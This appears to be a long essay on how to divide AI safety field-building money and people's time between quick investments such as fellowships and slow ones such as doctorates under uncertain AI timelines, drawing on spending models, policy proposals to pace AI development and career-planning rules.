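Both Nesov's argument and the case for training people to supervise AI depend on what AI still does badly. AI does well on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which is more than three working days for a skilled person.

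Models do worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it.

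The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

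On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These results suggest that today's models need a person to propose a good direction and judge what they produce. But the tasks come from a single organisation, whose staff mostly study trends in AI and don't develop alignment methods.

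The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work also looks large inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated levels in about a year and a half. Naam thinks they are growing much more slowly, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

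Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI has also found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People who can judge research are therefore useful now and probably will be next year, but a funder shouldn't count on the models' weaknesses lasting the six years of a doctorate.

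### People to direct and check AI research

As AI does more of the work, researchers spend more of their time choosing projects and checking results. Suppose a safety project takes four days to carry out and one day to check. If AI makes carrying it out ten times as fast, a researcher finishes a project in 1.4 days instead of five and spends about 70% of that time checking. Each additional researcher who can check results adds 3.6 times as many finished projects as before. Trained people would therefore become more valuable shortly before transformative AI arrives, until AI could also do the checking.

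Safety research may depend on human judgement for longer than research that makes AI more capable. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, an essay based on about a week's work, forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. The author scored five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how much the work depends on new insights and how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. A higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, with alignment theory lowest at 4.04.

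Feedback accounts for nearly all of that gap. If safety researchers could judge success as easily as capabilities researchers can, the difference between the averages would fall from 1.24 to about 0.06. People who design good tests for safety methods could therefore have a large effect, because AI systems could use those tests to improve their own work. The scores are rough personal judgements averaged with ratings from AI models, so the ranking matters more than the exact values.

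A commenter thought the essay's scores for task length were wrong. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new model is more capable could take weeks. Much alignment research might still proceed through shorter experiments, which would help it keep up, but someone would have to choose ones whose results are informative about the dangerous systems.

Companies also have to assign AI labour to safety. Cotra points out in her 80,000 Hours interview that AI companies plan to use AI to make AI safe, but none has committed a specific share of AI labour to it. Under pressure from competitors, a company might put nearly all of its AI labour into building the next model. The systems might also be excellent at AI research but bad at everything else, including safety. Informed staff could argue for giving safety a larger share and notice when the safety results weren't worth much.

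One risk for field-builders is that AI may replace junior researchers before it helps them do senior-level work. Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution. Few of the vacancies in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* were open to people early in their careers, though that count can't show whether AI caused the shortage. The best newcomers still find work, including the many Anthropic fellows who have gone on to full-time jobs there. But those fellows are highly selected, so their success is weak evidence of an average course graduate's prospects.

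One of Nesov's readers described a possible period in which AI companies are eager to hire experts to supervise large numbers of agents. People without recognisable credentials or good relations with those companies might not get the jobs. Someone who had published one respected paper could be in a better position than someone who had read widely but had produced no work of their own.

This supports redirecting established researchers and running fellowships that require people with research experience to choose their own experiments and defend the results. It gives little support to teaching beginners to write research code, because a beginner could take years to develop enough judgement to catch mistakes that AI systems miss, and by then AI systems may catch those mistakes themselves.

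### People whom governments and companies can hire quickly

Governments sometimes need experts much faster than anyone can train them. Bioethicists were ready when American officials wanted their advice in the 1970s, but the Census Bureau couldn't find enough experts in differential privacy. If a serious AI incident led a government to set up a new agency within months, its first staff would have to come from people who already understood the risks.

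Demand for AI safety workers could rise soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. If a law requiring independent testing put ten outside evaluators in each of six companies and gave a government agency 200 technical staff, it would need 260 people, roughly a tenth of the number who now work full time on AI safety.

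Taking all of them from existing safety teams would slow down research when it mattered most. It could also leave the government dependent on people who had recently worked for the companies they were inspecting. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies." Fellowships that mainly supply those companies add little to this independent expertise.

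People who have learned about AI safety can work in other fields until this demand arises. A lawyer or security engineer, for example, can take a 30-hour course and return to ordinary work. Suppose 1,000 people do so, and a crisis later leads governments to hire 50 of them. The courses take up about 15 person-years. If each person hired can start three months sooner than someone who had to learn the basics, governments gain 12.5 person-years. That is slightly less time than the courses took, but an hour during the crisis could easily be worth several beforehand.

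It is better to give short, specialised training to people who already have the hardest skills a job requires, such as auditing, computer security or writing regulations, than to produce a large pool of course graduates who might lack them. A government that needs someone to inspect a model's training run can't use people who have only read about training runs. Hiring rules could also delay an agency that wants to recruit. Organisers should keep in touch with the people they train and update the material, since someone who took a course in 2026 may know little about the systems of 2028.

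### Proposals to slow AI development

Policy could also delay AI progress, which would give slow investments more time. The people whom field-builders train could help bring about this delay by writing the rules or inventing a way to verify that companies follow them.

The idea now has support inside the leading AI companies. An open letter had 1,134 signatures from their employees when it appeared on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now lists 1,171. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

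The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Building those tools is a job for technical and policy researchers. John Schulman, a signatory, commented that AI companies should begin designing ways to coordinate even before the government gets involved.

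Amodei made more specific proposals in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new model when they begin to train it or deploy it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
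- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The proposals therefore come with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres. Stanton reports that Anthropic has also taken some steps voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to improve future models, and has moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

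The length of the wait between model generations matters a great deal to a field-builder. Suppose transformative AI is six model generations away and would otherwise arrive in two years. A 75-day wait after each generation would add at most about 15 months, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most 12 weeks. These are upper limits because engineers and older models would keep working during the waits. With the full 15 months, a new graduate who needs two years to make a first contribution could do 15 months of useful work before transformative AI arrives, instead of none. If a law requiring the 75-day wait had a one-in-four chance of passing in time, the average gain would be less than four months.

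A wait could also make people already in the field more useful. The essay on automated alignment research proposes that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Amodei's waiting period would allow this, since it restricts only using the model to make future models more capable. A company could use those weeks well if it had safety researchers with well-specified projects ready, but otherwise the model might go unused.

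Whether any of this becomes law is very uncertain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained in June that Congress can take several years to act while AI goes from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Cohen told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate. Voluntary steps are quicker, but Amodei acknowledged that the public could be put at risk if even one company defected.

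Past field-building has contributed to both sides of this problem. Amodei and Chris Olah helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and signed the letter ten years later. In between, they co-founded a company that now competes to build the most advanced models. Training more people who care about safety doesn't automatically slow AI down. The argument supports policy fellowships, outside evaluators and verification research much more than another general course for future AI engineers.

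Some of this preparation has to start before a crisis. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that ideas such as a US-China treaty to slow AI progress take years to become familiar, and that red tape slows governments' adoption of AI tools. Spending on public understanding may therefore produce few visible results after two years, even if a later agreement would be impossible without it.

### Work after transformative AI arrives

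People may still have useful work to do after transformative AI arrives. By the definition used here, AI that doubled the rate of technological progress would count as transformative even if people remained firmly in charge. They would have stronger systems to test, new laws to write, and perhaps several more generations of AI to prepare for. Cotra hopes society will do the necessary safety and governance work at each stage before moving to the next, with AI doing much of it.

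The value of a late recruit's work depends on the chance that people can still affect the outcome and on how useful the work is if they can. If a misaligned system takes control, almost nothing the recruit does afterwards will matter. If AI remains under human control but outperforms people at every part of safety research, the recruit might contribute very little to research but could still help decide how society uses AI. For example, if there is a 50% chance that people can still affect the outcome, and late work is then worth 40% as much as earlier work, the expected value of late work is a fifth of that of earlier work.

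That could be too generous. People are most likely to remain in control if AI turns out to be safer or easier to manage than expected, and in that case each additional year of safety work may reduce risk less. Late work would be most valuable if AI stayed manageable for a while but would become dangerous without further effort. Cotra's 12-month window would be such a period, but someone who became useful six months into it would have only six months left.

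Skills in law, diplomacy and crisis management should keep more of their value through this period than knowledge of how to run this year's models. Some physical preparations should also keep more of their value. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra wants people to start early on building things such as protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting pathogens. These would help against a biological attack planned by a person or an AI system. For technical researchers, the work they could do late in this period is better treated as an extra benefit of an investment than as the main reason to make it.

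### What survives a two-year timeline

The table compares the useful work each investment would produce if transformative AI arrived in exactly two years, in December 2028, with what it would produce over ten years without a deadline. The fellow already has research experience and works at a rate of half a unit a year for the first six months, then one unit a year. The professor moves half of the group's work to safety after a year, under the same assumptions as in the earlier comparison with a trainee. The policy professional needs a year to study and find a job. The doctoral student applies now and starts in autumn 2027.

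| Investment | Share of ten-year benefit kept | Share kept if later work is worth a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining current researchers in new methods every two years | Nearly all of the first course | Nearly all of the first course |
| Fellowship for someone with research experience | 18% | 34% |
| Redirecting an established professor | 17% | 33% |
| Short course for an experienced policy professional | 11% | 29% |
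| Doctorate | 5% | 24% |
| Recruiting a new graduate | 0% | 20% |
| Recruiting an undergraduate | 0% | 20% |
| New textbook or university centre | 0% | 20% |

These shares look low because even a steady worker who started today would produce only 20% of ten years' work by the deadline. The fellowship achieves about nine-tenths of that maximum. Its narrow lead over redirecting a professor means little, since a professor who changed topic within six months would come out ahead. The doctorate trails the fellowship more clearly, because even a student who started today would produce only half a unit in two years, compared with the fellow's 1.75.

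The policy course should probably rank higher than its 11% suggests. The table weights every year of work equally, but governments are likely to want advice most urgently in the last year or two before transformative AI. If one of those years were as useful as three ordinary ones, the professional would have done a quarter of ten years' useful work by the deadline.

A written research agenda doesn't fit the table because most of its benefit comes from what AI systems do with it later. If its author can finish it within six months, the share of its benefit it keeps is roughly the chance that someone has AI pursue it and can tell whether the results are right. A one-in-four chance would rank it above a fellowship, while a one-in-twenty chance would put it level with a doctorate. A funder can improve those odds by paying for tests of the results along with the agenda.

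## Dividing effort between quick and slow investments

A funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive has to decide how to split spending between quick investments, such as fellowships, and slow ones, such as doctorates. The same effort may make more difference on one timeline than on another, which the simple rule of matching the budget to the probabilities doesn't account for. Under that rule, a funder who gives early arrival a 30% chance would spend 30% of their money on quick work.

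Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. If it arrives early, $1 million of quick work would lower the risk of catastrophe by three in a million. If it arrives late, $1 million of slow work would lower the risk by one in a million. The expected reduction is 0.9 in a million for quick work and 0.7 in a million for slow work, so the next $1 million should go to quick work even though early arrival is less likely.

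Leverage is how much difference a given amount of effort would make if a particular timeline is correct. In a 2017 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt described it as roughly the effect that a year of someone's best work would have on the outcome. Leverage varies most between people when AI is close. If AI arrives next year, a technology adviser to a head of government might have a great deal of leverage, while a first-year undergraduate would have almost none.

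### Why effort may count for more if AI comes early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives two reasons to put extra effort into preparing for AI to arrive early. We have a better idea of what will help in that case, and fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.

The second reason depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of the total work to raise the chance of solving it by about the same amount. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field. This gives

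value of work on early arrival ÷ value of work on late arrival = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time AI arrives. The subscript 1 stands for early arrival and 2 for late.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt defined early arrival as within the next 20 years and late arrival as within the 50 years after that. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but by their estimates an extra year of work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as one on late arrival.

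That calculation ignores growth. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the total now still means 1% more decades later, and the benefit doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Late arrival was estimated to be about 4.5 times as likely as early arrival, but about three times as much work had already gone into preparing for it, so an extra year of work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as a year on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

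Only five people estimated most of the ratios, and replacing one person's answers with another's could reverse the result. But neither model made one scenario hundreds of times more valuable than the other, which is a reason to work on both.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for today. If the total amount of safety research grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese's curve gives for technical staff, it will be 6.7 times as large in twelve years as in two. An extra year of research done now therefore has 6.7 times as much leverage if AI arrives in two years as it does if AI arrives in twelve. This supports direct work and training people who are nearly ready, but not starting doctorates or recruiting undergraduates.

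*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives a career example of how leverage can change a decision. Somebody could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, but no more effective after that. With a single arrival date at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% more effective.

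But AI has no single deadline, since people will make important decisions both before and after it reaches any particular milestone. The essay therefore uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions will happen. If all these decisions together are worth 100 points, 15 fall before 2029, 45 between 2029 and 2036, and 40 later. By taking the degree, the student loses 15 points of work and gains 18 (40% of 45), so it is just worth taking.

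The essay then triples the weight on the period before 2029, because few people are working on the problem now and they can make a good guess at which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. The degree now loses 45 points and still gains only 18. The multiplier of three is crude, as tlevin acknowledges, because it comes from a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, but any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the decision. The result depends more on the assumption that the student does nothing useful for two years, which might not hold if the student did an internship or studied part-time.

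Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that someone who prepares for AI to arrive early can switch to slower plans if it doesn't, whereas someone who prepares for it to arrive late can't recover the lost years. Community building is a partial exception, because it takes many years of sequential work that can't be rushed at the end. Another reason to prepare for late arrival is that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later.

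How dangerous AI is also matters, but it can favor either quick or slow investments. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, so people should focus on those cases. If catastrophe is very likely, the few cases where humanity survives may mostly be ones where AI arrives late, and effort might do more good there.

Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are slightly stronger, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the chance of arrival is the same each year and the median is twelve years, that date is about six years away. For someone who gives equal weight to a two-year and a twelve-year median, it is only two years away. The suggestion is simple to use, but it leaves out the long tail that makes slow investments worthwhile.

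### What people gain by preventing a takeover

Lowering the risk of catastrophe is worth more if the future would go well without one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, accounts for this when comparing three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably reaches automation first. Progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have done little to prepare. Safety donors are rich but can't spend most of their money in time. By 2035, institutions have had years to get used to AI, though China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which gives people more time to react.

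The benefit of preventing a takeover by AI is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the future without one. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities:

- that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost all of the world's resources;
- that the world avoids other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic;
- that enough people with power have good values, or values that would become good if they thought carefully;
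- that society then reflects well and different groups strike good bargains.

The table gives the results, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By Taylor's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. They summarise this as about 30–50%. A handful of people can seize power more easily if advanced AI arrives very early, while authoritarian governments have more influence if it arrives very late. Taylor's 2045 figure looks slightly too low, because the four probabilities used to calculate it multiply to 0.16.

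All of these inputs are guesses. MacAskill's estimates are about a fifth of Taylor's or a little more, and the two are close only in how they compare 2027 with 2035. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. Their more useful point is that people comparing timelines should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

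A premium of 30–50% is also small compared with the other differences in leverage. If an extra year of research reduces risk several times as much on a short timeline, as Cotton-Barratt's first model suggests, a somewhat better future in 2035 doesn't outweigh that difference. The premium matters more for people whose work would reduce risk by similar amounts in both scenarios.

Forethought therefore gives different advice to different groups. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, in which skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. By then, new organisations will have had time to grow, and a slower transition might let donors pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. Forethought's tentative advice to those who want to improve the future in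 other ways, such as by preventing coups, is to look further ahead, to around 2045.

Among slow investments, student outreach is worth much less in the 2027 scenario, and building an AI safety community in China is worth more if AI arrives late. Funders still have reason to support quick work, because projects aimed at short timelines also build a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. An experienced researcher now has only about half as much time before the end of 2027 as when the note came out in January 2026.

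### How quickly funders should spend

Someone with money can also save it, which is hard to do with working time. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. The funder chooses how much to spend each year to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well:

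total = sum over all years of (chance AGI arrives that year) × (chance it goes well if so) × (discount)

The discount is 2% a year, mainly for other disasters that could make the work useless.

Each year, the funder's money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending, which builds up research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, while influence is the ability to get AI developers to act on the research. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23% more research or 15% more influence, so leaving all the spending until the last moment is inefficient. Influence also halves about every three years unless the funder renews it, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research loses only about 3% a year.

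The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S is preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is.

The table shows the share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The three difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

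| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending at most 3%. When safety is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing, and returns rise steeply only after much more. If the median timeline is 2050, it makes sense for a funder to invest its money until it has enough to reach those higher returns. If the median is 2030, there is no time for that, so the funder has to spend quickly.

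The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of his estimates for them. His starting assumption that money would grow by 20% a year relied on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the next month. Without that fortune, the same figures imply growth of about 6% a year since 2015. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but it stays above the 3% that funders were spending.

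Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a spending schedule that worked well on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. A funder who isn't sure of the inputs should therefore give more weight to these lower figures than to 35%.

### Why Dickens's funder spends less

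Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, also found that a funder should spend faster if timelines are shorter, but never more than 5% a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, spending peaked at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, the funder spent 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI hadn't arrived. With a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for 50 years.

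Most of the gap comes from whether the funder values money left over after AGI arrives safely. Dickens assumes it does, so every dollar spent on research has a cost even if humanity survives. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's essay also gave it none, and the funder in that draft spent a much larger share of its money each decade, under some conditions all of it.

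Other assumptions widen the gap. Dickens's funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so it gains less by starting early. In Cook and Corlouer's model, rushing is wasteful and maintaining influence takes repeated spending. Dickens's funder also decides only once a decade, which rules out a short burst of heavy spending.

Cook and Corlouer's assumptions seem closer to the truth for field-building, because money spent in the last year before AI arrives can't produce an experienced researcher. But an ordinary charity may have other good uses for its money afterward, so it should spend somewhat more slowly.

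A funder with $1 billion would spend $300 million more a year at a 35% spending rate than at 5%. That would pay for 2,400 fellowships on Anthropic's terms, far more than the field has mentors or jobs for, so the funder would also have to fund other things, such as computing or salaries for experienced people.

Waiting is also less attractive if other donors are about to give more. *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, an essay from this year's debate about saving, points out that many donors with wealth tied up in AI companies have promised money they haven't given yet. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now provides half of that year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument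 weakens Forethought's case for saving money to hire AI workers later.

### Dividing people's time

Neither spending model divides money between fellowships and doctorates, because it counts both as spending. A second model by Cook and Corlouer comes closer to doing so. In it, a group has a stock of skills, people and trust. The group can let the stock grow or "crunch" it, which means using some of it up on work that helps immediately. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan was to crunch 5–10% of the stock each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it was to crunch at most about 3% a year, with the heaviest crunching after the most likely arrival date.

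These results favour field-building strongly, perhaps too strongly, because the stock grows by 40% a year at first and the forecast gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer note that a real chance of early arrival would mean more crunching at the start. Even their 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, which is closer to the wait Toby Ord forecasts today than to the one the AI Futures Project forecasts.

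A commenter asked Dickens how the earlier model would apply to labour, and the answer was even more one-sided. Suppose the field had 1% of the workers it needed, recruiting increased that number by 20% a year, and the median for AGI was 2050. Under the model, everyone should recruit until 2050, and only then should about 30% of each decade's labour go into research. A workforce growing at 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so research could wait only because the model left decades for growth. Dickens was unsure that the calculation was right, partly because researchers, unlike dollars, are not used up by doing research. The break-even rule for recruiting is a better guide when AGI may be only a few years away.

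### What better timeline information is worth

If the best plan depends so much on timelines, it might be worth studying them more closely before spending. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast would improve the chance of success by 40% by learning that the earlier one was right and changing plans. In the reverse case, the improvement would be 20%. These are relative gains, so a 40% improvement turns a 10% chance of success into 14%.

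When safety was hard, however, funders gained most from learning that their confidence in short timelines was mistaken, because they could then save and invest money they had been about to spend.

Few funders are in either position. Changing the probability of the earlier forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even moving from 40% to 60% hardly changed the best schedule. Study is also unlikely to make an undecided funder nearly certain. Cook thought the gains would be smaller in the version of the model with random inputs. A funder who already gives both forecasts substantial weight can therefore stop refining the probabilities fairly soon, but a funder who is sure of one forecast has good reason to check it.

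### Kidd's rule for individuals

People starting a career can't divide their time as easily as a funder can divide money. Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed that many newcomers became convinced that AGI was close and dropped everything to work on it, although they lacked the research experience to make much difference. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, written around the start of 2023, Kidd suggests four steps:

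1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

"Argmax" is a mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The "~" in the title means "approximately", because Kidd thinks risk-averse people should choose a blend of the plans that would be of some use on all three dates.

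Suppose a graduate assigns probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the three dates. The table shows invented impacts for three plans. The "Own date only" column counts each plan's impact only for the date it was designed for, which is one way to read Kidd's rule. The last column counts its impact across all three dates.

| Plan | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | Own date only | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
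| Fellowship now (for 2027) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Two years as an engineer, then safety work (for 2032) | 0 | 12 | 14 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Doctorate (for 2042) | 0 | 1 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The doctorate is the best plan if we count only the AGI date it is meant for, but the worst if we count all three dates, because the other plans would also do a lot of good if AGI came late. Anyone using Kidd's rule would therefore do better to fill in the whole table, which takes only a few more minutes.

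One commenter objected that Kidd's years were too late. The commenter thought transformative AI would probably arrive within five years, so the exercise would lead people to make plans that would never help. They suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd replied that the three dates roughly reflected opinion in the community and that anyone could choose others. Kidd's dates look better so far, since 2024 has passed and 2026 nearly has without transformative AI. But one of Kidd's dates, 2027, is now next year. A newcomer today might use 2028, 2033 and 2043, or add more early dates if they find the AI Futures Project's forecast convincing.

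Another objection is that the rule leaves out the value of learning. People who plan as though they were certain of the date and of their own abilities see no reason to test either, and revisiting the plan every year won't help if they have learned nothing new. Suppose a graduate has a one-in-four chance of being very good at research. A doctorate would be worth 20 units if they are and 4 if they aren't, or 8 on average, while an engineering job would be worth 9. The job looks better on average, but if a three-month project could show whether they are very good at research, they could choose afterwards and expect 11.75 units, minus any value lost to the delay.

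People's estimates of their own impact can also be biased. One commenter had often heard people choose a doctorate because they thought they would have no effect if timelines were short, and believed they drastically underestimated what they could do, especially in governance and outreach. Another had seen people with a machine learning background make useful contributions within a year, and thought that being one of 300 researchers was probably more useful than being one of 1,500. People who like the idea of a doctorate can also always find reasons to expect long timelines, and Kidd warns them not to adjust their probabilities to suit the plan they prefer.

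People may also struggle to act on the result. If someone thinks AGI is seven times as likely to come early, but that their work would have eight times as much impact if it came late, then under the rule they should prepare for a future they don't expect. One commenter worried that this could make them less productive, which would easily cancel such a narrow advantage.

### Why a community should spread its effort

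Kidd asks readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed the rule. If many newcomers had similar skills and forecasts, they would all choose the same plan, and the field would do almost nothing to prepare for the other dates. One commenter thought that if they all chose doctorates, the community would produce less research in the meantime.

An invented example shows why this would be a mistake. A community of 100 people believes AI has a 40% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late. Quick work helps only if AI arrives early, and slow work only if it arrives late. In either case, the benefit is ten times the square root of the number of people doing the kind of work that helps, so four times as many people achieve twice as much.

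| People on quick work | People on slow work | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 31 | 69 | 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |

If everyone does slow work because late arrival is more likely, the hundredth person adds 0.3 units on average. Moving that person to quick work would add 4. The advantage shrinks as more people move and disappears once about 31 have. An even split is almost as good as the best one, so a community doesn't need precise probabilities to avoid most of the loss.

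The best split depends much more on differences in leverage than on small changes in timelines. If quick work had twice as much effect when AI came early, the best number of people doing it would rise from 31 to 64. This is another reason to spend less time on those changes and more on finding out what different kinds of work achieve.

Individuals should usually still specialise. Suppose a security engineer can produce four units of quick work a year or three of slow work, while a student can produce half a unit of quick work or three of slow work. If each divides their time equally, together they produce 2.25 units of quick work and three of slow work. If the engineer does only quick work and the student only slow work, they produce four units of quick work and three of slow work. Delaney likewise thinks that staff at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high school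 students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

Cotton-Barratt's talk describes how a community could coordinate its effort across timelines. Its members would discuss how likely each scenario is, how much leverage they have in it and how quickly returns diminish. Each person would then ask where the community falls short of the best mix and which gap they are well placed to fill. Cotton-Barratt thinks people should plan most projects with one main scenario in mind, because those who look for something useful on every timeline can miss the best opportunities on any of them.

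A project designed for one timeline shouldn't cause harm if AI arrives on another. If campaigners announced that AI would definitely arrive within five years and it took 25, people might ignore the next warning. A fellowship that tells its participants to abandon all long-term plans carries a similar risk on a smaller scale.

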